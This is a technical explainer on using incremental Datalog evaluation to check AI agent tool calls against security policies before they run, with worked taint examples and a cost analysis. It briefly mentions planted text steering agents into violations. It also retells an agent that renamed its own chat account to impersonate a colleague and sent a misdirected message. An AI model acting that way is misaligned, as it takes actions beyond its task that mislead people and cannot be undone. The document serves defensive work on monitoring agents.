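# Incremental Datalog evaluation for checking agent runs step by step

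## How a rule check before a tool call works

Incremental Datalog evaluation keeps the conclusions of a set of logical rules up to date as facts change, without deriving every conclusion again. One recent use is to control AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It requests a file, a database query, an email or a payment, and ordinary software carries out the request. An operator can write prohibitions into the model's prompt, but the model may misapply them, and text that an attacker has planted in a file or web page can lead the model to violate them. Alternatively, a separate program, called the checker, can intercept each request before it reaches the tool and test it against fixed rules.

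*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called FORGE in the later version of the paper. The request alone is often not enough to decide whether an action is allowed. For example, whether an agent may send an email can depend on a confidential document that entered its conversation many steps earlier. FORGE therefore keeps an event graph, a record of the run in which messages, tool calls and results are nodes, and an edge from u to v means that v may depend on u. A plain log would lose this information. When two agents work in parallel, it puts their messages in one sequence without showing which message informed which action. A candidate action is a tool call or other action that the agent has requested and the checker has not yet released.

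### Facts, rules and the fixed point

Datalog came out of database research. *What you always wanted to know about Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) presented it as a query language based on logic programming. A Datalog program works on facts, and base facts are those that come directly from the run or its surroundings. The table lists the base facts for a seven-event run adapted from an example in FORGE. In this run, an agent reads a vendor's file, then a confidential internal file, and then asks to send an email outside the company.

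| Event | What it is | Base facts |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | system message with the agent's instructions | none |
| v1 | the user's request | Edge(v0, v1) |
| v2 | call to read a vendor's file | Edge(v1, v2) |
| v3 | the vendor's file, which nobody has vetted | Edge(v2, v3), Untrusted(v3) |
| v4 | call to read an internal file | Edge(v3, v4) |
| v5 | the secret contents of that file | Edge(v4, v5), Secret(v5) |
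| v6 | candidate action: an email to an outside address | Edge(v5, v6), ExternalSend(v6) |

Palumbo and colleagues connect the email directly to both the vendor's file and the secret. In the adapted run, each event depends on the one before it, so a fact has to be passed along the chain, but the verdict is the same.

Rules produce derived facts from facts already known. Five are enough for the example:

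```
Tainted(x)   :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(y)   :- Tainted(x), Edge(x, y).
HasSecret(x) :- Secret(x).
HasSecret(y) :- HasSecret(x), Edge(x, y).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

*Modern Datalog*, a set of lecture notes by Krötzsch, explains that ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and letters such as x, y and a are placeholders that any event can fill. So an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second of those rules is recursive because Tainted appears on both sides. The HasSecret rules carry secrecy along the edges in the same way, and the last line forbids any external message that untrusted input and a secret may both have influenced.

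To evaluate the rules, the checker looks for every way to fill in the placeholders so that all of a rule's conditions match known facts. Each match is a rule firing, and it produces the fact on the left of the ":-". The checker adds these new facts to the known facts and repeats the search.

| Round | New derived facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tainted(v3), HasSecret(v5) |
| 2 | Tainted(v4), HasSecret(v6) |
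| 3 | Tainted(v5) |
| 4 | Tainted(v6) |
| 5 | Deny(v6) |
| 6 | none |

The sixth round adds no new facts, so the evaluation has reached its fixed point. Deny(v6) is among the conclusions, so the checker blocks the email. An investigator can find the reason by tracing the rule firings back from Deny(v6) through the chain of edges to the two base facts, Untrusted(v3) and Secret(v5). Krötzsch points out that an engine can apply the rules in any order and end with the same set of facts. This is valuable for a security check because any two correct engines will reach the same verdict.

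The derivation doesn't examine the wording of the email. Tainted(v6) means only that the vendor's file may have influenced it, so the rule will stop some harmless emails. How many depends heavily on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. The agent completed 33% of harmless tasks under a policy that refused consequential calls from any context containing untrusted content, and 63% under rules that traced where the target of each action came from.

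The evaluation always finishes because plain Datalog rules can only combine names that already occur in the facts. With seven events, the relations Tainted, HasSecret and Deny can each hold at most seven facts, for a total of 21. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the checker stops within 22 rounds. Krötzsch shows more generally that a relation with k places has at most d^k possible facts over d names, and that for a fixed set of rules, evaluation time grows polynomially with the size of the record. Palumbo and colleagues require guaranteed termination because the agent waits while the check runs, and a check that might never end could be used to disable the system.

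A polynomial number of facts can still be large. FORGE's general-purpose relation for tracing influence, Depends(y, x), contains every pair of events in which y depends on x directly or through other events. It has 21 facts on the seven-event chain, compared with four for Tainted, and 79,800 on a chain of 400 events.

Recursion makes such tracing possible. Without it, a policy could look back only a fixed number of edges and would miss a secret that passed through one more intermediate file. Some policy languages instead provide a built-in test for whether one node of a graph can reach another. Palumbo and colleagues prefer recursion because it also allows conditions along the path, such as stopping taint at an event where somebody has reviewed the content.

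### Rules with "not"

Many policies turn on something that has not happened. An agent may not make a payment, or open a medical record, unless a supervisor has agreed to it. Two more rules express this:

```
Approved(a) :- Approves(s, a), Supervisor(s).
Deny(a)     :- Protected(a), not Approved(a).
```

None of the seven events is a protected call, so these rules don't change the example's fixed point. They would apply to a candidate payment, pay1, with the base fact Protected(pay1) and no recorded approval. The checker cannot derive Approved(pay1), so it treats that fact as false and derives Deny(pay1). Treating facts that can't be derived as false is called the closed-world assumption. It suits authorization well because a protected call is refused when its approval is missing.

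Rules of this kind can express fairly exact requirements. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws its tasks from the workflows of a large payments company, requires that an approval match the operation and terms the agent actually carries out, come from someone with the authority to give it, and exist before the operation runs. The Approves fact pairs s with a, which covers the terms provided that whoever records the fact has compared them. The Supervisor condition covers authority. The timing needs no rule, because an approval that arrives after the check is not in the record when the checker reads it.

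The word "not" does bring a danger that plain Datalog avoids. The absence of a fact proves something only once every attempt to derive it is over. Suppose that a policy author, meaning "whatever we do not deny is approved", adds this rule:

```
Approved(a) :- Protected(a), not Deny(a).
```

At the start neither Approved(pay1) nor Deny(pay1) holds, so both rules with "not" fire. When the rules are applied again to that result, neither fires. The conclusions keep alternating and never reach a fixed point. If an engine runs the rules one at a time, the first rule to run blocks the other, so the order of the two rules in the file decides whether the payment goes out. Krötzsch shows the same behaviour with a pair of rules that make a person an adult if not underage, and underage if not an adult.

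Stratified negation is the usual remedy. The author, or the engine, gives each relation a level number. A relation's level must be at least as high as that of every relation its rules use without "not", and strictly higher than that of any relation they use under "not". Base facts take level 0, Tainted, HasSecret and Approved take level 1, and Deny takes level 2. The checker brings level 1 to its fixed point before it evaluates level 2, so the absence of Approved(pay1) is final by then. The author's extra rule fails the test because Deny and Approved would each have to be higher than the other. The textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog* gives a quick way to detect such circles from the rules alone, so an operator can reject a faulty policy before any agent starts. It also proves that all valid numberings lead to the same conclusions. FORGE makes its final decision one level above Deny. It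 releases an action only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it, so a denial always overrides a permission.

If the rules contain no "not", a growing record can only add conclusions, so once v4 is tainted, no later event makes it clean. A rule that contains "not" can lose a conclusion when a new fact arrives. For example, when a supervisor approves pay1, Deny(pay1) no longer holds, and a checker that has stored it must remove it.

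### Before the effect, and again at every step

The checker could let actions run and examine the record afterwards, which would be enough for some rules. It would not be enough for actions that change something outside the agent's own system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run contained 98 agent actions but only two changes to the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have undone neither.

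The same applies to payments. Zhao and colleagues treat an unauthorized payment as a violation even if the recipient returns the funds. In one of their cases, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, so a $60 payment breaks the requirement as soon as it goes through, even if it is later refunded. In four runs of their benchmark, an agent met its goals and finished above the required reserve after falling below it earlier, which a check of the final state would have missed. A checker also cannot simply run a command to find out what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the command may leak data before anything can block it. The checker therefore has to reach a verdict on v6 while v6 is still a request.

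Since nobody can tell in advance which two of 98 actions will matter, the checker has to check all of them. The short example needs three checks, because v2, v4 and v6 are all tool calls. At v2, the record contains two base facts, both edges. The rules derive nothing, so the checker allows the read. At v4, there are five base facts, and the rules derive Tainted(v3) and Tainted(v4), but the checker allows this call too because reading a file is not an external send. At v6, which is an email, there are nine base facts and seven derived ones, including Deny(v6). The checker can't rely on an earlier verdict, because the same email would have passed in place of v2.

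Real runs are much longer. The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191.3 tool calls per run in tests by Zhao and colleagues, about 70% more than the reference solutions needed. If each call adds only two events, the call and its result, the last check in such a run covers about 380 events, and earlier checks have already covered nearly all of them.

The checker can evaluate its rules in two ways. Full re-evaluation discards the earlier conclusions and derives everything again from the base facts. Incremental evaluation keeps them and works only from the delta, the facts added or removed since the last check. Between the checks at v4 and v6, the delta consists of four base facts: Edge(v4, v5), Secret(v5), Edge(v5, v6) and ExternalSend(v6). A full re-evaluation at v6 derives seven facts, while an incremental one already has Tainted(v3) and Tainted(v4) and derives only the other five. Saving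 two derivations is trivial, but the saving grows over the run because earlier conclusions accumulate while the delta mostly stays the same size.

Incremental evaluation saves work, but it requires more memory and bookkeeping and allows a new kind of error. A checker that keeps its conclusions between steps can hold a stale one, which can't happen if it starts afresh each time. For example, a stale Approved(pay1) would let a payment through after the supervisor had withdrawn approval. An incremental checker must also clean up after a refusal. In the design of Palumbo and colleagues, a denied action never enters the graph, so after refusing v6 the checker must drop v6's two base facts and the three conclusions about it. The first version of their system used an incremental engine. FORGE instead uses one derived from Soufflé, a conventional Datalog engine, but they list incremental evaluation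 as a possible extension, mainly for long sessions.

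## Evaluating every rule from scratch at each step

Naive evaluation is the simplest way to reach a fixed point. In every round, the checker applies every rule to all the facts it has, even when this repeats a match from an earlier round. The seven-event run has seven derived facts, each with only one derivation, so seven rule firings would be enough, but naive evaluation takes 31.

| Round | Tainted rules | HasSecret rules | Deny rule | Total firings | Repeats |
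|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In round 4, for example, the Tainted rules fire four times, but only the firing that produces Tainted(v6) is new. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Datalog* explains that facts never disappear during the evaluation of plain Datalog, so a rule that has fired once fires again in every later round. The repeated facts take up no extra space, but searching for matches takes time even when the result is not new. Krötzsch (2025), in *Lecture 14*, counts 37 matches for a small program that finds all connected pairs on a chain of four edges, although there are only ten such pairs.

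The checker also repeats work from one check to the next. At v4 it derives Tainted(v3) and Tainted(v4) in five rule firings, then discards both facts and derives them again at v6. If the run continued for another hundred tool calls, the checker would derive Tainted(v3) again at each one.

An engine can avoid repeating firings within a check by tracking which facts are new in each round, even if it keeps nothing after the check. Practical engines do this, so later counts include each possible firing once per check. Such an engine still repeats firings from one check to the next.

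### The cost of a long run

The counts below assume a run in which every event depends on all earlier ones. Agent runs come close to this because a language model normally reads the whole conversation before it writes the next message. Palumbo and colleagues therefore give each model message an edge from every message in the history the model read. Tool results have fewer incoming edges, so real event graphs are sparser and the counts are upper limits for a run of a given length.

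Rule firings are a reasonable unit of work. *Precise Complexity Guarantees for Pointer Analysis via Datalog with Extensions* (2016) uses an evaluation method in which the number of times a rule can fire limits the time spent on it. The general-purpose relation for tracing influence takes two rules:

```
Depends(y, x) :- Edge(x, y).
Depends(y, x) :- Depends(y, z), Edge(x, z).
```

The second rule fires once for every three events x, z and y in that order. With n events, that is C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 firings, or about 166 million for 1,000 events. None of them produces a new fact, because every pair of events has a direct edge, from which the first rule has already derived the same fact. The engine still has to carry out each firing to detect that its result is a duplicate.

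The recursive Tainted rule fires once for each edge that leaves a tainted event, so it fires at most C(n,2) = n(n−1)/2 times, or 499,500 times for 1,000 events. It reaches this limit if the first event is untrusted. If the checker starts from scratch at every step, adding up the counts for run lengths from 1 to n gives totals of C(n+1,4) for Depends and C(n+1,3) for Tainted.

| Events | Depends, last check | Depends, all checks | Tainted, last check | Tainted, all checks |
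|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19,600 | 249,900 | 1,225 | 20,825 |
| 380 | 9.1 million | 864 million | 72,010 | 9.1 million |
| 1,000 | 166 million | 41.6 billion | 499,500 | 167 million |

A run with 191 tool calls produces roughly 380 events. If calls and results alternate, checking only tool calls instead of every event would roughly halve the totals. In the longest run, half of the 41.6 billion rule firings occur in the last 160 or so steps, so the delays are worst when a long task is nearly finished.

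An incremental engine that performed each Depends firing only once would need 166 million firings over the whole run, while fully re-evaluating Tainted at every step needs 167 million. In this model, replacing Depends with Tainted saves about as much work as evaluating Depends incrementally.

On sparser graphs the rule can matter far more. Suppose that each of 1,000 events depends directly only on the one before it, and that the policy author writes the recursive rule with Depends on both sides of the join:

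```
Depends(y, x) :- Depends(y, z), Depends(z, x).
```

The doubly recursive rule joins long stretches of the chain, so it finishes in about a dozen rounds, where the earlier rule takes about 1,000. *Optimal Convergence of Iterative Methods for Datalogo* (2026) notes that the doubly recursive form is no faster despite needing exponentially fewer rounds. The reason is the number of firings, which on this chain is 166 million for the doubly recursive rule and 498,501 for the earlier one. *Finite-Choice Logic Programming* (2024) gives the general result, based on work by McAllester: when the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of events, n, the work grows with n³ for the doubly recursive rule and n² for the other. Even an incremental engine has to perform those 166 million firings once, whereas a checker that derives Tainted from scratch at all 1,000 steps of the same chain needs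 at most 499,500 in total.

The order of a rule's conditions also matters, because McAllester's measure counts partial matches, in which only the first one or two conditions hold, as well as complete ones. The Deny rule begins with ExternalSend(a), so a run with one email produces one partial match. If the rule began with Tainted(a), the same run could produce a thousand, nearly all of which would fail at a later condition.

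A one-column label such as Tainted(v6), however, doesn't show which untrusted event may have influenced the email. A policy that must connect a particular approval to a particular request needs a two-column relation. If a policy only has to distinguish a few kinds of source, its author can give each kind its own label. In the 1,000-event model, this takes less computation than Depends for up to about 330 labels.

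### Narrowing each check

A checker that keeps no conclusions can still reduce its work further by selecting rules by tool name. The only Deny rule in the example concerns external sends, so the checker can release the file reads at v2 and v4 without deriving anything. If the policy also requires a permission for each call, the checker must still run the rules that could permit the read. The first version of Palumbo and colleagues' system let authors attach a tool pattern to a rule so that a refusal came with the right explanation. A checker could use similar labels to determine which rules to skip.

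Selecting rules by tool name doesn't speed up the slow check at v6, which needs all five rules. It also helps little with general-purpose tools. A command shell can read a file or send an email, so nearly every rule applies to it. The list of tools also has to be complete. If somebody installs a second mail tool and forgets to list it as an external send, the checker skips the Deny rule and the email goes out. The checker should therefore either apply every rule to an unlisted tool or refuse the call.

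The checker can also apply the rules only to facts about events in the candidate action's backward slice, which is the set of events that the action depends on, directly or through other events. It finds the slice by following edges backwards from the action, visiting each event once. Palumbo and colleagues define a policy's verdict in terms of the action and its slice, since the slice contains everything that could have influenced the action.

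Evaluating only the slice of the latest action helps when several agents work separately. Suppose five agents have produced 200 events each, and every event depends on all earlier ones from the same agent. Deriving Depends for the whole record takes about 6.6 million recursive firings, while deriving it for the slice of one agent's latest action takes 1.3 million. The advantage shrinks once the agents read each other's messages, because the slice must then include each message's history. In the seven-event run, the slice of v6 contains all six earlier events, so slicing saves no work.

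A slice can also change the verdict. If a supervisor revokes an agent's right to send email, and the agent sends one before reading the message, the revocation is outside the slice and a rule that refuses revoked senders doesn't fire. If the agent hasn't read an approval, the checker wrongly refuses a payment that the supervisor has allowed. A limit on total payments by all agents also needs events from outside the slice, and facts such as Supervisor(s) don't belong to any event. A slice is safe only for rules that depend only on the action's own history and on background facts that the checker always includes.

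### Working backwards from Deny(v6)

The checker only needs to know whether Deny(v6) holds, yet ordinary evaluation derives every conclusion and then looks that one up. The lecture notes *Lecture 9* call this "very wasteful" in the case of a program that computes all paths in a graph to find what one node can reach. Goal-directed evaluation starts from the question and derives only facts that might help to answer it. The magic-sets rewriting makes an ordinary engine behave in this way by adding relations that record which facts are needed. For the question Deny(v6), the rules become:

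```
NeedDeny(v6).
NeedTainted(a) :- NeedDeny(a), ExternalSend(a).
NeedTainted(x) :- NeedTainted(y), Edge(x, y).
Tainted(x)     :- NeedTainted(x), Untrusted(x).
Tainted(y)     :- NeedTainted(y), Edge(x, y), Tainted(x).
NeedSecret(a)  :- NeedDeny(a), ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a).
NeedSecret(x)  :- NeedSecret(y), Edge(x, y).
HasSecret(x)   :- NeedSecret(x), Secret(x).
HasSecret(y)   :- NeedSecret(y), Edge(x, y), HasSecret(x).
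Deny(a)        :- NeedDeny(a), ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line is the question. The second line makes the taint of v6 relevant because v6 is an external send. The third extends that relevance backwards along the edges, from v6 to v0. The engine finds that v3 is untrusted and carries taint forward to v6 in the usual way. HasSecret becomes relevant only once the taint reaches v6, and its relevance also extends back to v0. The secret at v5 then reaches v6, and the last rule derives Deny(v6). *Evaluation of Datalog* states a theorem that the rewritten program always gives the same answer as the original.

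On this run, the rewritten rules take 21 firings, 14 of which only produce Need facts, while the original rules take seven. Every event is in the history of v6, so the rewriting has no irrelevant events to skip. It also adds work in the 1,000-event model, where passing the need backwards uses every edge once and roughly doubles the work of computing Tainted.

The result is better at v4. The question is NeedDeny(v4), but v4 isn't an external send, so no rule fires. In effect, the rewriting has selected the rules by tool, and for an external send it also restricts the facts to the slice. *Goal-Driven Reasoning in DatalogMTL with Magic Sets* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a rule of the same shape as the taint rule, in which a user takes part in spreading a social media post by interacting with somebody who already has. When the question is whether a user named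 Arthur took part, the rewritten program derives nothing about users with no chain of interactions to him, who could be most of a network of millions.

The largest saving comes when the policy uses the two-column relation:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Depends(a, u), Untrusted(u),
           Depends(a, s), Secret(s).
```

If the candidate action is the last of 1,000 events, the rewritten program needs only the Depends facts about that action. With the first version of the recursive rule, the count falls from 166 million firings to 498,501, close to the cost of a taint label. But an author could just as well have written the recursion from the other end:

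```
Depends(y, x) :- Edge(z, y), Depends(z, x).
```

The meaning is the same, but a query about the action now leads to a query about every earlier event. The engine therefore derives every pair, which again takes 166 million rule firings.

The original taint rule has a similar weakness because it lists Tainted(x) before Edge(x, y). A rewriting that processes the conditions from left to right would reach Tainted(x) with only y known, so the engine would have to compute every tainted event. The program above avoids this by swapping the two conditions. Alviano, Leone and colleagues (2019) found in *Enhancing magic sets with an application to ontological reasoning* that when the rewriting fails to pass on a known value in this way, it can leave both a restricted and an unrestricted copy of the same rule in the program, and the engine then does part of the work twice. They fix this by deleting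 the restricted copy, which has become useless. *Precise Complexity Analysis for Efficient Datalog Queries* offers a related transformation that produces simpler rules and needs less space when relations have many arguments.

Rules with "not" can cause a more serious problem. The approval rule for payments still works after the rewriting, but the following policy, modelled on an example by Alviano and colleagues, does not. It matches events that a supervisor has reviewed even though some of their input is unreviewed.

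```
Reviewed(x)  :- SignOff(s, x), Supervisor(s).
Passes(x, y) :- Edge(x, y), not Reviewed(x).
Gap(x, y)    :- Passes(x, y), Reviewed(y).
```

These rules are stratified: Reviewed comes first, then Passes, then Gap. Suppose the checker queries Gap(v3, y), the reviewed events that v3 feeds into. The rewriting limits the search for sign-offs to events that Passes has reached, so Reviewed now depends on Passes, which already depends on the absence of Reviewed. This creates a cycle through "not", so an engine that works level by level can't run the new program. Alviano and colleagues solve this by tracking dependencies as they add rules and leaving out any rule that would create a new cycle. Their version keeps stratified programs stratified, though it may derive some facts that the query doesn't need.

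### Advantages of keeping no conclusions

With full re-evaluation, a verdict depends only on the policy and the base facts at that moment, so no stale conclusion can affect it. When an approval is withdrawn or an email is refused, the checker needs to remove only base facts. It can still be wrong if the record is wrong, for example if an edge is missing, but so can an incremental checker.

Recovery after a crash is also simple. FORGE saves the event graph to durable storage each time it registers an event, so a replacement process can load the graph and evaluate the next action without reconstructing the facts its predecessor had derived. Several processes can also share the work if each has an up-to-date copy of the graph, because none holds derived facts that the others lack. An investigator can reproduce an old verdict using only the policy and the record as they stood at the time.

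Evaluating every rule from scratch requires no special procedure when the policy changes. If an operator adds a rule halfway through a run against sending customer data abroad, the next check applies it to the whole history. An incremental checker would first have to work out what the new rule implies for all the old events. If the operator removed a rule, the checker would have to find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it.

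Evaluating every rule from scratch repeats work at each step, but the amount is small on short runs. All the checks in a 50-event run together need at most 249,900 recursive firings, even with the computationally heavy Depends relation and no narrowing. That is about half as many as a single taint check can need after 1,000 events.

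## Semi-naive evaluation of newly arrived facts

Naive evaluation repeats every earlier rule firing in each round. A firing can be new only if it uses at least one fact that the previous round added, so semi-naive evaluation searches only for firings that use such a fact. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Bancilhon and Ramakrishnan, who published it in 1986.

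### Delta rules

The engine rewrites each recursive rule so that one condition matches only the delta, here the facts from the previous round. The taint rule becomes:

```
Tainted(y) :- ΔTainted(x), Edge(x, y).
```

In round 4 of the example, ΔTainted contains only Tainted(v5). The rule fires once, for the edge from v5 to v6, whereas the Tainted rules fire four times under naive evaluation. One delta rule is enough because the edges don't change during a single evaluation. This is why, according to *Lecture 9*, the method is well suited to rules with only one recursive condition.

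A rule that joins two changing relations needs more care. Let A ⋈ B stand for all the matches between the facts of A and the facts of B. When ΔA and ΔB arrive, the new matches are:

```
(ΔA ⋈ B_new)  ∪  (A_old ⋈ ΔB)
```

The left-hand part covers every match that uses a new A fact. The right-hand part covers old A facts that match new B facts. The only remaining matches are between two old facts, which the engine has already found. If the right-hand part used A_new instead of A_old, the engine would find every match between two new facts twice.

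Krötzsch (2025) gives the general form in *Database Theory*. A rule with m conditions on derived relations becomes m delta rules, each with the delta in a different position. Conditions to the left of the delta use the old version of their relation, and conditions to the right use the current one. On the four-edge chain for which Krötzsch counted 37 naive matches, this method needs 14. Semi-naive evaluation never repeats a firing, but four of the 14 still derive a pair the engine already has, because two events three or more edges apart are connected through more than one midpoint.

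In *A Differential Datalog Interpreter*, Stephenson (2023) writes the two delta rules for the same program without separate old and new versions. If both rules read the current relation, the chain takes 18 matches instead of 14 to reach the same conclusions.

### The algorithm and why it is complete

The procedure below takes a set of facts the engine has already processed, called old, and a set of facts that have just arrived.

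```
update(old, arrived):
    delta := arrived − old
    while delta is not empty:
        new     := old ∪ delta
        derived := {}
        for each rule  H :- B1, ..., Bm:
            for j := 1 to m:
                find every match with
                    B1 ... B(j−1)  in old,
                    Bj             in delta,
                    B(j+1) ... Bm  in new
                add the resulting H facts to derived
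        old   := new
        delta := derived − old
    return old
```

The proof that semi-naive evaluation misses no conclusions relies on the rules being monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. All rules without "not" have this property. If old is either empty or already at its fixed point when the procedure starts, then at the start of each round, every firing that uses only facts in old has already put its conclusion into old or delta.

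If a match among the facts in new uses only facts in old, its conclusion is already present. Otherwise, at least one condition matches a fact in delta, and we call the leftmost such condition Bj. Every condition to the left of Bj matches a fact in old, so the engine finds this match when the inner loop reaches j, and at no other value of j. The next round therefore starts with the same guarantee. Once delta is empty, no firing can add anything to old, so old is a fixed point. Monotonicity ensures that the conclusions carried over from the shorter record are still correct for the longer one.

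The argument also shows that each possible firing happens exactly once, however many calls to the procedure the run is split across.

### From one check to the next

A checker can use this procedure to evaluate the policy from scratch by starting with an empty old and passing in the complete record. It can also continue an earlier evaluation by passing in the stored facts and only the base facts that have arrived since, which avoids repeats between checks as well. An engine whose documentation mentions semi-naive evaluation may support only evaluation from scratch.

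To continue an evaluation, the checker has to keep every derived fact. It also needs delta rules for the base relations, because edges and labels arrive between checks:

```
Tainted(x) :- ΔUntrusted(x).
Tainted(y) :- ΔTainted(x), Edge(x, y).
Tainted(y) :- OldTainted(x), ΔEdge(x, y).
```

These rules look up the edges that leave a given event and check whether a given event was already tainted. Each lookup needs an index, because otherwise the engine would scan the whole relation, and a step with a single firing could take as long as a search through the entire record. Stephenson warns that the indexes, delta relations and set operations can add more work than they save if they are poorly implemented.

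To avoid repeating work, the first delta must contain only the newly arrived facts. Stephenson describes handling additions by restarting the loop with all derived facts as the delta. This gives the right conclusions, but the engine would repeat every recursive firing, because each one uses a derived fact.

Suppose the engine processes each event in the seven-event run as soon as it enters the record. When v5 arrives, two rule firings produce Tainted(v5) and HasSecret(v5). The agent then requests the email, and v6 adds two base facts.

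| Round | Delta | New derived facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge(v5, v6), ExternalSend(v6) | Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) |
| 2 | Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) | Deny(v6) |
| 3 | Deny(v6) | none |

Three firings produce the verdict, compared with seven from scratch. The Deny rule fires only once, although Tainted(v6) and HasSecret(v6) are both new in round 2. When the engine matches HasSecret(a) against the delta, it looks for Tainted(v6) among the old facts and doesn't find it. An engine that had done nothing since the check at v4 would need five firings at v6, because it would still have to process v5. If the engine processes events as they arrive, it does that work while the model is composing its next request.

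All three conclusions concern v6 itself. Edges run only from earlier events to later ones, so a new event can't change the labels of the events before it. The checker can therefore hold v6's facts and conclusions in a separate set, which it merges into the stored facts if it releases the email and deletes if it refuses.

### Savings over a long run

The saving is much larger in the 1,000-event model, where every event depends on all earlier ones and the first event is untrusted. The last event arrives with 999 edges, each from a tainted event, so the recursive taint rule fires 999 times instead of 499,500. For Depends, the last event first gains 999 facts directly from its edges. The recursive rule combines each of these facts with every edge into the earlier event, so it fires C(999,2) = 498,501 times instead of about 166 million.

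| Events | Depends, last step | Depends, whole run | Tainted, last step | Tainted, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,176 | 19,600 | 49 | 1,225 |
| 380 | 71,631 | 9.1 million | 379 | 72,010 |
| 1,000 | 498,501 | 166 million | 999 | 499,500 |

Each firing happens only once, so the whole run takes as many firings as a single evaluation from scratch at the end. At the last of n steps, the incremental engine does 3/n as much work as an evaluation from scratch for Depends, and 2/n as much for Tainted.

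For Depends, goal-directed evaluation with the rule written in its favourable direction needs the same 498,501 firings at the last check and stores nothing between checks. For Tainted, it needs about a million firings, compared with 999 for the incremental engine. Stored conclusions therefore help most when the policy uses simple labels.

The direction of the Depends rule affects an incremental engine differently. Suppose each of 1,000 events depends directly only on the one before it. With the form that suits goal-directed evaluation, the engine derives the last event's indirect dependencies one at a time, over 998 rounds. With the other form, which begins with Edge(z, y), the new edge matches all 998 stored facts about the previous event in one round. Both forms take 998 recursive firings, but each round has some fixed overhead, so the second is likely to be faster.

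The table assumes that labels arrive together with their events. If a scanner identifies the first event as untrusted only after 1,000 events, taint spreads along all 499,500 edges in a single step. The total number of firings for the run stays the same, but that one step takes as many as a full re-evaluation. An operator who needs a verdict within a fixed time has to allow for such steps, even if they are rare.

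### Theoretical limits for append-only records

Database researchers study this problem under the name incremental view maintenance, which means keeping a query's result current while its data changes. Many of their results give amortized times, which are averages over a sequence of updates, so an occasional step can still be slow, like the one caused by a late label.

In *Insert-Only versus Insert-Delete in Dynamic Query Evaluation*, Abo Khamis, Kara and colleagues (2023) study full conjunctive queries, which are single rules without recursion or negation that keep all their variables in the result. Such a query is acyclic if its conditions can be arranged in a tree where the conditions containing any given variable are connected. They prove that if the database starts empty and facts are only added, an engine can maintain any acyclic full conjunctive query in amortized constant time per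 insert. After each insert, the engine can list the full result, or only the change, with a constant delay between items.

For cyclic queries, the total time for N inserts grows as N^w, where w measures how far the query is from a tree. A triangle query on a graph has w = 3/2, so each insert takes about √N time on average. In both cases, the bound for facts that arrive one by one matches the bound the paper uses for evaluating the finished database once.

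Deletions can remove this advantage. The following rule lists the secrets that may have influenced each external message:

```
Leak(a, s) :- ExternalSend(a), Depends(a, s), Secret(s).
```

If Depends is treated as input, the rule is acyclic and takes amortized constant time per insert. When facts can also be deleted, Abo Khamis and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve amortized O(N^(1/2 − ε)) time per update for any ε > 0, where N is the number of updates, unless the online matrix-vector multiplication (OMv) conjecture is false.

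In the OMv problem, an algorithm receives an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, which it may preprocess. It then receives n vectors and must multiply the matrix by each one before it sees the next. Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak conjectured in *Unifying and Strengthening Hardness for Dynamic Problems* (2015) that this takes essentially n³ time in total. *Answering Conjunctive Queries under Updates* (2017) explains that receiving the vectors one at a time is crucial, because an algorithm that had them all at once could use fast matrix multiplication.

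A fast way to maintain Leak would solve this problem. The Depends facts record where the matrix has a 1, and the Secret facts record where the current vector has a 1. To find one entry of the product, the procedure inserts ExternalSend for that row, checks whether Leak has any result, and deletes the fact. Each vector takes a few times n updates, so all n vectors take on the order of n² updates. If the average update took much less than n time, the total would be much less than n³. The procedure needs deletions because the Secret facts for one vector must be removed before the next vector arrives.

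The conjecture still stood in November 2026, when Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) derived new bounds from it in *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection*. But in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, had used an algorithm discovered by the AI model Claude to refute two of the field's central hypotheses, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about shortest paths in graphs. Their work also refuted three variants of the OMv conjecture, so a bound that depends on the original is weaker evidence than a proof.

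The bound also concerns worst cases, which may be very different from an agent run. Abboud and colleagues note that OMv takes only about n² time when the matrix has VC-dimension 1. VC-dimension measures how varied the patterns in the rows are. In the 1,000-event model, each event depends on the previous event and everything that event depends on, so the rows of the dependency matrix are nested and its VC-dimension is 1.

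The insert-only theorem does not cover recursion, but *Size Bound-Adorned Datalog* (2026) connects the two by treating each derived relation as a view and feeding the delta from every round, as a batch of inserts, into the rules that use that relation. The recursive rules then require more computation only because they process more facts.

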